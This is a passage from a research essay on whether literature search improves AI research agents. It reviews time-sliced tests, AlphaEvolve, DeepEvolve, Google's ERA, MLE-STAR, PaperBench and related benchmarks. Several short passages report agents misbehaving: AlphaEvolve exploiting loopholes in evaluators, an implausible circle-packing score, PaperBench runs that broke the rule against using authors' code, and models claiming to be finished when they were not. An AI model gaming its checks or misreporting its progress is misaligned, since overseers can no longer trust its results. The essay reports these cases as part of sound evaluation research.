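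Here, as in Weitzman's model, there are more ideas than anyone can develop, so it matters a great deal how well the candidates are ranked. Smalheiser and colleagues observe that the safest predictions are also the dullest, so ranking by plausibility favors dull ones. If the steroid dexamethasone helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids probably help too, and a specialist would think of that without a computer. A prediction further from existing knowledge is more surprising but, other things being equal, less likely to be true.

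### Time-slicing

Researchers often evaluate discovery methods by time-slicing, because testing thousands of predictions in a laboratory is impractical. They give the method only the literature published up to a cut-off date, then check its predictions against later publications.

One common measure is precision among the top k, the share of the k highest-ranked predictions that later appear. Suppose a method ranks 10,000 candidates, of which 200 later appear. If 8 of its top 50 are among those 200, its precision is 16 percent. Picking 50 candidates at random would find one on average, so the method does eight times as well as chance.

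Other measures score the whole ranking, for instance by the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure. A method can score well on such a measure and still be of little practical use. Suppose 400 of 100,000 candidates are successes, and a method's upper ranks capture 80 percent of the successes and only 10 percent of the failures. Those ranks hold 320 successes and 9,960 failures, so 97 percent of the tests would be wasted.

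Tshitoyan and colleagues ran the best-known time-sliced test in 2019, on thermoelectrics, materials that turn heat into electricity. According to *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, they applied a program called Word2Vec to 3.3 million materials-science abstracts from 1922 to 2018 and gave it no chemistry beyond the text. The program assigned each of about 500,000 words, including chemical formulas, a list of 200 numbers. The researchers then ranked materials by how closely their numbers matched those of the word "thermoelectric".

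They repeated this for each year from 2001 to 2018, using only the abstracts available at that point. On average, a material ranked in the top 50 was eight times as likely as a random material to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years. Three of the top five materials from 2009 had given positive results within a decade.

Random materials are an easy baseline, however, because many lack a band gap (a range of energies that electrons cannot have), which makes them poor prospects. Against random materials that do have a band gap, the advantage fell from eight times to three. Physicists can estimate band gaps by simulation, so discarding the materials without one would do about 2.7 times better than chance (8 ÷ 3) without any reading. On this task, basic modelling, which counts as engineering skill, can therefore provide part of the advantage that the text provides.

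Word2Vec is also closer to the old word-counting than it looks. The same essay cites a 2014 proof by Levy and Goldberg that the program approximately compresses a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict. The thermoelectric result shows that this table can hold a lot of useful information when the literature is large and the property has a name.

### Hybrids of old and new methods

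Recent systems use language models for the parts that don't require originality. In Preiss's system, the language model Command R+ extracts relations from abstracts after seeing ten worked examples. The ordinary A-B-C model generates the candidates, and a language model then removes any it classifies as common knowledge.

Preiss tested the extraction step by generating candidate links from papers published in January and February 2023, then looking for the same links in papers from March 2023 to the end of 2024.

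| Source of relations | Candidates | Share that later appeared | Candidates per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemRep | 207,123 | 0.32% | about 310 |
| Language model | 124,086 | 0.45% | about 220 |

A higher percentage of the links on the language model's list later appeared, but SemRep's longer list contains more of them in total, about 660 against 560. Any real laboratory would prefer the language model's list because it couldn't test every link. Both percentages are low partly because the follow-up was short and the database held few papers from after May 2024.

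The filter for common knowledge is harder to trust. Preiss tried it on 50 drug trials that began in May 2024 or later, and Command R+ classed 70 percent as established knowledge. In nine of the ten such cases Preiss examined, the trial compared a possible new treatment with existing ones that published work already linked it to, so the filter was picking out small steps from existing knowledge. But a filter that discards most of what doctors consider worth a clinical trial could also discard many of the most useful predictions.

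In SKiM-GPT, another hybrid from 2025, an older program called SKiM finds A-B-C connections by counting shared terms. A language model then reads the relevant abstracts, scores the user's hypothesis and explains the score. Its scores agreed closely with those of four biologists on 14 hypotheses. This makes it useful for checking a long list of hypotheses, but agreement with biologists about what the abstracts support does not establish that a hypothesis is true.

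### Leakage

Time-slicing works only if the method uses no information from after the cut-off date. Tshitoyan and colleagues could guarantee this by training a new model for every year, because Word2Vec takes little compute to train. Elicit, which sells software for searching papers, notes that academic researchers cannot afford to train large language models this way.

Preiss's test has a small leak of this kind. Command R+ was trained on text up to October 2023, about seven months into the period that supplied the answers. The model extracted relations but did not propose links, so this probably had little effect on the 0.45 percent. The leak could matter more in the filter, which might reject a good prediction as common knowledge because the model was trained on the paper confirming it.

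The people who design the methods can also introduce hindsight. For more than three decades they have mostly tested new programs on the same few discoveries, often only Swanson's two. Preiss's system rediscovered both, along with two others. A designer who knows the answer can keep adjusting a program until fish oil ranks near the top, so rediscovery is a minimum requirement but poor evidence that a method will find anything new.

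A better safeguard is to use results that are newer than the model. Luo and colleagues did this for neuroscience in 2024 with a test called BrainBench. They took abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. Language models and neuroscientists then tried to pick the real one. On average, the models were right 81.4 percent of the time and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

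The models chose whichever version was less surprising as text. They did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, which suggests that they also used the background and methods. Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none.

BrainBench is good evidence that language models learn patterns in the scientific literature that specialists miss. The task is much easier than discovery, though, because someone had already chosen the question, designed the experiment and narrowed the answer to two possibilities. The training data of a 2026 model also probably includes the 2023 papers, so a high score from it would be much weaker evidence.

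In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues built a system to predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. It combined a paper-search tool with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on the outcomes of earlier experiments. It was right 77 percent of the time on ideas from papers newer than the underlying model, and 63.6 percent of the time on unpublished ideas, which had no paper that could have leaked into the training data.

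Standard models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing on the published pairs, even with the same search tool. On this task, finding the relevant papers helped a model little unless it had also learned from the results of past experiments. Scientists usually acquire that kind of judgement by running experiments, but here a model gained at least some of it from the results of other people's experiments.

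### Publication and truth

Even without leakage, time-slicing measures what scientists later publish, and only indirectly what is true. A correct prediction counts as a failure if nobody has tested it yet. Tests that look only for shared terms can also count a wrong prediction as a success, since a paper reporting that a drug failed mentions both the drug and the disease. Elicit adds that most new pairings are trivial, like "diabetes" with "blood sugar".

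The thermoelectric test has a version of this problem, because its eightfold advantage is based on which materials scientists chose to study. Scientists often turn next to materials that resemble the ones they know, so a program could score well by predicting their habits, even if the materials were poor. Predicting habits cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Tshitoyan and colleagues' rankings also correlated with the materials' power factor, a measure of how well a thermoelectric performs.

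The source papers can also be wrong. If, hypothetically, 70 percent of published findings were correct, an inference from two of them would have sound premises 49 percent of the time, and a chain of four only 24 percent. Some newer systems follow such chains and can reach more distant conclusions, but with weaker support. More thorough reading could help by finding the hidden refutations on Davies's list, but the A-B-C model is designed only to find links, not reasons to doubt them.

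Kastrin and colleagues describe several other unsolved problems. Many programs depend on standard vocabularies, which few fields outside biomedicine have, and on experts to sort through the output. Most programs read only abstracts, which often leave out the conditions under which a finding holds. Deep-learning systems often give no understandable reason for a prediction, so a scientist has little basis for deciding whether to spend a year on it. Other researchers often can't repeat the published work because the original data are missing.

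### The few predictions that reached an experiment

Smalheiser and colleagues, who all work on literature-based discovery, count about 25 specific hypotheses from the field's main research groups and a few others, and report that experiments have confirmed some of them. They also count 1,928 publications from 1989 to 2021 that mention literature-based discovery. Most of that effort went into methods. Elicit had an interest in the opposite conclusion, but judged in 2025 that literature-based discovery on its own "still remains mostly a theoretical undertaking".

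Elicit's best example of success is the arthritis drug baricitinib. In January 2020 the company BenevolentAI searched for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, using knowledge graphs built from the literature together with other machine-learning methods. Within two days it had narrowed 378 candidates to six, and it chose baricitinib for its safety record and strong binding to its target protein. In a clinical trial, patients given the drug recovered faster and died less often, and American regulators authorised emergency use that November.

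Baricitinib was an unusually favourable case. Doctors already knew how safe it was, and Preiss notes that an existing drug can skip six or seven years of early research, so testing it cost much less than testing a new drug. Choosing it also relied on laboratory knowledge of how drugs bind to proteins. More recent AI systems have also needed laboratory work, which supported hypotheses they proposed from the literature.

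The small number of successes may understate how much can be discovered from published literature. Few working scientists use these tools, partly because of awkward software and a lack of training, according to Smalheiser and colleagues. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* argues that anyone with a really good method would also have a reason to keep it secret and patent the discoveries. Neither explanation is evidence that better methods exist.

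Reading alone can produce lists in which good candidates are several times more common than they would be by chance, and it has pointed to a few treatments that seem to help some patients. So far, it has not provided a way to know which candidates are right without testing them, so the value of a better list depends on how many candidates a laboratory can test. At Preiss's rates, a laboratory that can test ten candidates should expect 0.03 matches from SemRep's list and 0.05 from the language model's. A laboratory that can test 10,000 should expect 32 and 45. The language model's list improves both laboratories' results by the same 40 percent, but this means 13 more matches for the larger laboratory and almost none for the smaller one.

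## Experiments that add or remove literature search

Ideas are often easiest to test in software, where a coding agent can write a program, run it and score it in minutes, then repeat this hundreds of times. Researchers can run the same agent with and without literature search. This comparison measures the value of reading more directly than time-slicing does, but most of these experiments don't vary engineering skill.

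### Evolving programs

Many of these agents imitate evolution. A language model proposes code, an evaluator scores it, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025).

The user supplies a description of the problem, an evaluator and a starting program, which can be very crude. In each round, AlphaEvolve puts a program from its database in a prompt, along with some other programs and their scores. A language model suggests changes to the code, the evaluator runs the changed program, and AlphaEvolve stores the result in the database. It favours programs with high scores but keeps some variety, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that a later one needs.

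On mathematical problems, each program usually searches for an improvement on the best answer so far, within a fixed time such as 1,000 seconds. One call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, had stood for 56 years.

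AlphaEvolve has no literature-search step, although users can add papers to the prompt. Its results therefore count against the strongest version of the claim, that hard problems always require both abilities, but only if the model was not relying on literature it learned in training. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that, on one of their 67 problems, AlphaEvolve produced a construction very close to one in a paper they had not given it. The model could have remembered the construction from training or worked it out.

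They also found that a single fact from the literature can make a big difference. They asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest Nikodym set it could find, a special set of points in a finite grid of q² points. Its first sets left out roughly q log q points. They then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, and it eventually found several. When q is 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million. The hint didn't explain how to build such a set, so the gain came from knowing that a better answer existed, not from literature synthesis.

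A run without literature search may still benefit from the user's years of reading. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better for experts in the problem than for other users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months discovering the hidden constraints that a good setup had to include.

The evolutionary machinery may matter less than it appears. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that calls a language model once per round and has no evolutionary database. The script broke ten records for $28. It did not search for papers, but it downloaded the current records, which gave it a number to beat. That number played a similar role to the hint about Nikodym sets.

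### Adding literature search to the loop

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, added literature search to this kind of agent and measured the difference. Each round of their system, DeepEvolve, has six steps:

- **Plan:** a model writes search queries about ways to improve the current program.
- **Search:** another model looks these up online, including in PubMed, and summarises the results.
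- **Write:** a third model compares the possible ideas and turns the most promising into a short proposal with pseudocode.
- **Code:** a coding model edits the program's files, and a debugging model gets a limited number of attempts, such as five, to fix any errors.
- **Evaluate:** the evaluator runs the program and scores it.
- **Select:** a database of up to 25 programs supplies the next one to improve, plus others as inspiration.

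DeepEvolve improved the starting program on all nine tasks that Liu and colleagues tried, by 0.39 to 666 percent. They also ran it on two of the tasks without the literature search.

| Task | Starting score | Best without search | Best with search | Share of gain reached without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular prediction | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.815 | 25% |
| Circle packing | 0.389 | 2.735 | 2.981 | 91% |

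The first task is to predict the side effects of drugs from their molecular structure. Without search, the best program appeared in the first generation. With search, the best program appeared in the fifth generation and used ideas such as hiding recurring chemical substructures and training the model to reconstruct them. That idea draws on both chemistry and machine learning, and a model making small changes to existing code may never find it.

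In circle packing, the program has to fit between 26 and 32 circles into a square with sides of length 1, and the score is the sum of the radii, averaged over the seven circle counts. The evaluator captures the whole problem, so there is less outside knowledge to find. The starting program was written for exactly 26 circles and often produced invalid layouts for other counts. A program that packed one count well and failed on the other six would score about 0.39, almost exactly the starting score. Much of the gain therefore came from getting the program to produce valid layouts, which is engineering work.

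The last column of the table depends heavily on the starting score. If the circle-packing program had started at 2.6 and the two final scores had stayed the same, evolution without search would have supplied only 35 percent of the gain. The difference between a quarter and nine tenths is therefore partly due to one starting program being good and the other being broken.

The score of 2.981 is also impossible under the rules that Liu and colleagues describe, because the radii of n non-overlapping circles in this square can add up to at most about 0.537√n, which averages 2.89 over the seven sizes. Either the evaluator accepted some overlapping circles or it calculated the score differently. If 2.735 is a valid score, evolution without search had already achieved at least 93 percent of the possible gain. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in evaluators, for instance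 when one checked a condition only at certain points.

The molecular result is more believable but still weak evidence. Liu and colleagues report one score for each version and no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the 0.018 difference is due to chance. The version without search also lost the planning and the written proposal, so some of the benefit may come from planning before coding. Because Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, the team used an open reproduction called OpenEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a rival open system beat both OpenEvolve and another competitor on six of nine problems with matched budgets, so a better system without search might have reduced the difference.

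The experiment also has no version with literature but without coding, which the two-by-two test requires. If an uncoded proposal is assumed to leave the starting score unchanged, the interaction would be +0.018 for molecules and +0.246 for circles, but only because a program cannot improve unless its code changes. Giving the same literature to a weaker and a stronger coder would be more informative.

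### Ideas that fail because of bugs

Liu and colleagues separately tested the effect of DeepEvolve's debugging model, which offers a way to vary coding ability. Across seven tasks, an average of 50 percent of new programs ran successfully without debugging and 88 percent with it. The share rose most for predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade, from 13 to 99 percent. Translating images of chemical structures into text remained difficult, though the share rose from 19 to 49 percent.

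A program that does not run scores zero, however good the idea behind it. In the vaccine task, 100 proposals yield 13 working programs without debugging and 99 with it, and the evaluator can choose only among those. Turning ideas into working programs is the bottleneck that Weitzman's theory predicts when ideas are plentiful.

Liu and colleagues' AI judge rated the new ideas as more original and, in some cases, harder to implement. If literature search produces harder ideas, debugging should help more when search is on, a positive interaction. But Liu and colleagues report only how often programs ran, not how debugging changed the best score, and they did not test debugging with search off.

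*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) found a similar effect in an agent that carries out whole research projects. The agent completed all ten test projects with self-repair but only six without it, despite three attempts at each. Those six tended to be easier, so comparing only the quality of finished work would make the version without self-repair look better than it was.

### Ideas from papers in Google's tree search

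Google's Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA, has produced more impressive results. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe it as a language model that rewrites scientific software to raise a score. Every version of the program stays in a tree, and ERA can return to any of them if the current line of work stalls. It picks the version with the highest value of

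r + c√N / (n(1 + V)),

where r is a measure of the version's rank by score, n is the number of versions, N is the total number of visits to all of them, V is the number of visits to this one, and c is a constant. The first term favours good programs and the second favours those that ERA has rarely tried to improve.

Aygün and colleagues gave ERA ideas as text in its prompt. Its results on 16 practice competitions from Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, improved substantially when the prompt included standard advice on how to win. For scientific tasks, they used summaries of papers, combinations of methods, and proposals from two Google research agents.

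Aygün and colleagues ran their most detailed test in genomics. Laboratories measure gene activity in single cells in slightly different ways, and software has to remove the resulting differences without erasing real biological ones. With no advice, ERA beat every method on the public leaderboard. The researchers then gave it summaries of nine published methods, one at a time, and its version scored higher than the original for eight of them. The best was 14 percent better than the top published method.

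That program combined two published methods, although its prompt had described only one. ERA added the second on attempt 429, using one method to correct the data before using the other to find similar cells. The researchers confirmed that the combination mattered by editing the code by hand. This is an unusually clear case where combining methods helped, but ERA found the combination through a long search over code, and the idea for the second method probably came from the model's memory.

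The researchers went on to try every pairing of 11 methods, and they tested ideas from the two research agents as well.

| Source of the idea | Methods tried | Beat the whole leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, or one published method | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| Pair of methods | 55 | 29 (53%) |
| Gemini Deep Research | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| AI co-scientist | 12 | 1 (8%) |

Hybrids of two methods succeeded no more often than single methods. 24 hybrids beat both of the methods they combined, but about 18, a third of the 55 tested, would be expected to do so if each hybrid were only as good as those methods. The research agents come closest to automated literature synthesis, and only 5 of their 21 ideas beat the leaderboard, compared with about half of the ideas from established methods.

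Combining methods worked better in forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. ERA's main model had an average error score of 26, against 29 for the official US ensemble, which pools forecasts from many teams. In a separate three-week comparison, ten of 26 hybrids beat the ensemble, compared with only one of eight models that reproduced a single team's method. Some of the best hybrids combined a model of how disease spreads with a statistical model of recent trends. Averaging different forecasts often reduces error, so combining methods may help more in this task than in others.

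These results don't isolate what the papers added. In genomics, nine papers meant nine extra searches, and the best of nine searches will usually beat a single search even if the papers are useless. A fair comparison would use the best of nine ERA runs without the papers' advice. ERA also beat the entire May 2025 leaderboard in general time-series forecasting without any supplied papers, by building a separate solution for each dataset.

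ERA's search, which improves earlier programs, can achieve more than a much larger number of fresh attempts, though how much more depends on the model. Aygün and colleagues compared 128 steps of ERA with the best of 1,000 separate attempts by the same language model, using five models on two tasks. ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons. The error in forecasting flu fell from 92.39 to 72.70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 85.03 to 84.56 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

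### Looking up newer methods

A language model may know about a good method and still choose an old one. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often suggested logistic regression, a simple statistical method, even for classifying text. The paper's agent first searches the web for four suitable machine-learning models and example code for each. It tests all four and merges the best into a first solution. It then disables parts of the program one at a time to see which matters most, and focuses on improving that part.

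With Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR won medals in 43.9 percent of attempts on 22 Kaggle competitions, compared with 25.8 percent for AIDE, an agent that relies on the model's own knowledge. Nam and colleagues also report a rise from 25.8 to 63.6 percent, but the higher figure was achieved with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the rise combines the effects of changing the agent and the model.

There is some evidence that the web search helped. For image classification, AIDE mostly used ResNet, a design from 2015, while MLE-STAR mostly chose newer models and won medals in 37 percent of attempts, compared with AIDE's 26 percent. But the two agents differ in much more than search. When MLE-STAR doesn't combine several solutions, its overall medal rate falls to 37.9 percent. The remaining 12-point lead over AIDE could come from search, targeted improvement or extra checks on the code. Nam and colleagues'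 ablations leave the web search in place, so they can't separate its effect from the other two.

MLE-STAR's extra checks can matter a lot. In one competition, removing its check for data leakage raised accuracy on practice data from 81.9 to 86.8 percent but lowered accuracy on the real test from 80.3 to 73.4 percent. The code had used the answers to help make its predictions, a mistake that reading about a better model would not have fixed.

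### Proofs with three levels of access

Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ran one of the cleanest tests of literature access. They asked an agent to prove 51 results from 24 papers, mostly on the mathematics of optimization, and varied its access to literature while keeping the agent, language model and tasks the same. In the middle condition, a search tool returned abstracts from before a cut-off date, which was chosen to exclude the papers that contained the answers.

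| Access | Proof score out of 100 | Complete proofs |
|---|---|---|
| No web | 70.28 | 18 of 51 |
| Earlier abstracts only | 75.16 | 20 of 51 |
| Live web | 80.82 | 29 of 51 |

The first and last rows differ by 11 proofs, and the abstracts account for two of them. Miao and colleagues warn that the live web can include the published proofs themselves, so some of the other nine may involve looking up the answer. Others may be legitimate, because the live web also gives access to the full text of older papers, and an abstract rarely explains a proof technique in enough detail to reuse it. Comparing only the first and last rows would count both kinds as gains from literature search.

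Two extra proofs out of 51 could easily be luck. The rise of nearly five points in the proof score, which gives credit for partial progress, is better evidence of a small benefit. How the agent organised its work mattered more. Given the same abstracts, the language model scored 59.25 when simply prompted, and the best rival agent scored 68.05. PACE scored higher than both without web access.

This is close to a two-by-two test, with simple prompting as the weaker builder and PACE as the stronger one, but it lacks a run of simple prompting without the abstracts. If that run had scored 57, the abstracts would have added about 2 points to the weaker builder and 5 to the stronger one, a positive interaction. A score of 50 would have meant a gain of about 9 points for the weaker builder, and so a negative interaction. Running this condition could settle the question for theorem proving, which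 is only a small part of engineering.

### When the search finds little

The benefit from literature search may be small only because the search was bad. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that research agents found on a topic with those that experts had cited. The best agent found 21 percent of the expert-cited papers, and a retest with three newer agents reached at most 25 percent. If DeepEvolve's search was similarly poor, its extra 0.018 in molecular prediction came from a fraction of the useful literature. A perfect search might still add less than four or five times as much, because the most useful papers may also be the easiest to find.

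In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), agents that planned their own searches did no better than an ordinary retrieval system at finding papers that had inspired later research. In about half the cases, none of the agent's searches returned the inspiring paper. The agents' top results also omitted many of the inspiring papers that their searches had returned. When a paper did reach the top results, the agents could usually explain its value in much the same way as the researchers it had inspired. These agents seem to have more trouble finding and selecting the right papers than understanding them.

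Adding papers also makes the prompt longer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that length alone can change how a model behaves, so a good control would give the agent irrelevant papers of similar length. Without this control, any harm from the longer prompt could partly hide the benefit of the knowledge in the papers.

Other experiments change several things at once. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent design an image-recognition system for ten weeks. The agent's first hypothesis, made before it had access to papers, produced about 80 percent of the total gain on a small benchmark. Progress later stalled, then resumed after the researchers gave the agent access to the literature. They also allowed it to make new kinds of code changes at the same point, so either change could explain the recovery.

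Sometimes literature research is hard to separate from the rest of a system, even in principle. The agent in *MetaVideoAgent* (2026) improves its own tools for understanding long videos, and it bases its literature research on reviews of its past mistakes. The researchers therefore removed the reviews, the diagnosis of errors and the literature research together. Accuracy then fell from 42.86 percent at the start to 22.69 percent after the first update, while the full version eventually reached 59.66 percent. We can't tell from this experiment how much the literature research contributed to the difference, and it might have been most of it or almost none.

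*Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (2026) attributes most of its system's improvement to evolving the agent's workflow and a smaller part to a knowledge base. On planning and scheduling problems, a language model alone was right 62.9 percent of the time, simple evolution raised this to 75.8 percent, and the full system reached 87.0 percent.

Literature search can also keep a team from spending months on work that someone else has already done, a benefit that scores for a program's speed or accuracy don't measure. *Agon* (2026) describes a research agent whose automated literature search found two closely related robotics papers in under two hours, including one that a manual review had missed.

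A coding agent may find useful ideas in existing code as well as in papers. *Research driven agents*, a post on the software company SkyPilot's blog, describes a coding agent that studied papers and competing projects before trying to speed up llama.cpp, a program for running language models. Five of more than 30 experiments worked, and text generation became 15 percent faster on one type of processor and 5 percent faster on another. One important lead came from the project's own code for graphics chips, which already contained shortcuts that the code for ordinary processors lacked.

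## Experiments that supply the idea and test the building

An experimenter can tell an agent what works and ask it to build that, rather than give it a search tool and see what it finds. If the agent still falls short of the people who published the idea, the bottleneck is the building, and finding more papers would probably not have closed the gap.

Suppose a published trick cuts a program's running time from 100 seconds to 80. An agent that doesn't know the trick gets to 98 seconds, and the same agent with a full description of it gets to 92. The description saved 6 seconds, but the agent fell 12 seconds short of the published result when turning it into code. Repeating both runs with an agent that codes better would complete the two-by-two test.

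This kind of test supplies the right idea, so it estimates how much an agent would gain from a perfect literature search. It is weaker evidence that poor engineering explains the remaining failures. A description can leave out details the agent needs, and an agent that misreads a description gets the same low score as one that understands it and writes bad code.

### Reproducing the records of a training race

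The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as quickly as possible. Entrants train the model on eight graphics processors until its prediction error on web text falls to a fixed level. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

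Every record comes with its code, so anyone can see what each winner changed. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the early records into tasks. The agent starts with the code of one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the fraction of the speed-up it recovers,

(t₁ − t) / (t₁ − t₂),

where t₁ is the training time of the starting record, t₂ that of the next record, and t the agent's own. If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent gets to 9.5, it recovers 25 percent.

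Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, gave some agents no hint and gave others pseudocode (an outline of the code change), a prose description, a short paper about the change, or a combination of these. They tested four models with five ways of organising the search for a better program, and repeated everything three times, for 6,840 runs.

Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20 percent of the speed-up on average. With hints, the averages across the five search methods were:

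| Model | Pseudocode | Prose description | Short paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41% | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 9% | 18% | 23% |

The short paper is the closest of these to what a literature search would find, and it helped none of the models much. Pseudocode helped o3-mini more than twice as much as the paper did, although both described the same change. The pseudocode was already partway from idea to code. It may also have contained details that the paper left out, in which case missing knowledge explains some of the difference. But even with the pseudocode, o3-mini left 59 percent of the speed-up unrecovered, and missing knowledge is a much less likely explanation for that.

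R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it attempted the complicated changes in the hints and produced buggy code, whereas without a hint it often left the program mostly unchanged. Because the same pseudocode helped one model and hurt another, the interaction is positive whatever the units, as the forecasters' claim predicts if R1 is the weaker engineer.

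The last column of the table complicates this result. All three hints together raised R1 to 34 percent, almost level with o3-mini, which did slightly worse with three hints than with pseudocode alone. R1 had looked weaker at engineering, but it gained a great deal from fuller documentation, perhaps because it needed more information, or the same information in several forms.

More reading did not always help. One record depended on FlexAttention, a programming tool that may have been too new to appear in the training data for R1 and o3-mini. Zhao and colleagues gave both models a blog post explaining the tool with worked examples, but R1's score on that record fell from 9 to 7 percent and o3-mini's fell from 10 to 6 percent.

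Code can run without doing what the hint described. Gemini's programs crashed less often than the other models', yet Gemini recovered less of the speed-up than o3-mini. DeepEvolve's debugging model, which mainly raised the share of programs that ran, addresses only crashes.

Zhao and colleagues also made o3-mini build on its own work instead of starting each task from a human record. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speed-up, 20 percent of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60 percent of the second when it started from the human code. Small faults in one step made the next harder, much as the O-ring model predicts.

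### Replicating papers from the text

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) set agents the larger task of rebuilding from scratch the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. The agents received clarifications from the papers' authors and could browse the web, but could not use the authors' code. The researchers caught 10 of 646 runs breaking this kind of rule and scored them zero.

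One of each paper's original authors helped write its marking scheme, which is a tree. The top of the tree is the replication as a whole, which splits into main results, then smaller parts, and finally items that an attempt either passes or fails. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these items in total. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the parts below it. If a branch has two items with weights 3 and 1 and the agent passes only the first, the branch scores 75 percent.

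Each item is used to check whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. Before marking, the researchers run the agent's code on a fresh machine, so an agent can't get credit for typing in the published numbers. A language model marks the attempts because a human expert would need tens of hours for each one. On attempts that people had also marked, the model scored 0.83 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

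The first scores were low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0 percent, OpenAI's o1 13.2 percent, and the other four models less than 10 percent. On three of the papers, people who had or were pursuing doctorates in machine learning reached 41.4 percent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 reached 26.6 percent. The model led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

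Much of the early shortfall came from poor persistence. Most of the models stopped early, reporting that they had finished or were stuck. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and told the models to work in small steps, o1's average score rose from 13.2 to 24.4 percent, even though it had the same papers and knowledge as before. Claude's score, however, fell under the new instructions.

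A cheaper version of the test, called Code-Dev, grades only whether the code looks correct, without running it. On Code-Dev, o1 scored 43.4 percent, compared with 24.4 percent on the full test. Its scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated across attempts (0.48).

In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published PaperBench scores of 93.0 for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.8. These are all Code-Dev scores, so they should be compared with o1's 43.4, not Claude's original 21.0. The gain is still very large. Some of it could come from leakage, because the original code for almost all the papers is online and a 2026 model may have trained on it, or from Qwen's use of a different AI judge.

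Models of the same generation do much worse when somebody runs the code and the subject is less familiar. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) set 93 replication tasks outside machine learning, on subjects such as antennas, optical chips, chemistry and robotics. Agents got the paper, a task specification and the specialist simulation software. An expert had already produced a working version of every task within the same computing limits, so all of them were possible.

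The best agent, built on GPT-6-Astra, averaged 59 percent and fully reproduced 13 of the 93 results, meaning it scored above 90 percent on each. Qwen3.8-Max averaged 47 percent and fully reproduced five. There were 71 results that none of the ten agents fully reproduced. Average scores ranged from 34 percent for radio-frequency filters to 84 percent for computational materials science, so engineering skill does not carry over evenly from field to field.

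Agents often got the simulation to run without fully reproducing the paper. Of 304 attempts that scored at least 80 percent both for setting up the scientific model and for running it, only 53 counted as full reproductions. In one task on an optical component, GPT-6-Astra got full marks for running the simulation but 41.9 percent for whether its results supported the paper's claim. Wu and colleagues trace such failures to errors in the parameters, the physical set-up or how the agent extracted the result. Some of these are engineering mistakes, and others may come from gaps in the paper that an expert in the field would know how to fill.

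### When skilled people build the ideas

The tests so far start with ideas that people have already shown to work. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang at Stanford reversed this design by having skilled people do the building and comparing an AI agent's ideas with those of experts.

The first study collected only opinions about the ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 natural-language processing researchers to write one idea each, on topics such as reducing bias or improving accuracy through better prompts. For the same topics, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet retrieved up to 120 papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, which limits the benefit of generating more.

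A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style so that the writing wouldn't reveal their origin. In a small check, experts who tried to tell human ideas from AI ideas did no better than guessing. Then 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing their source. They gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

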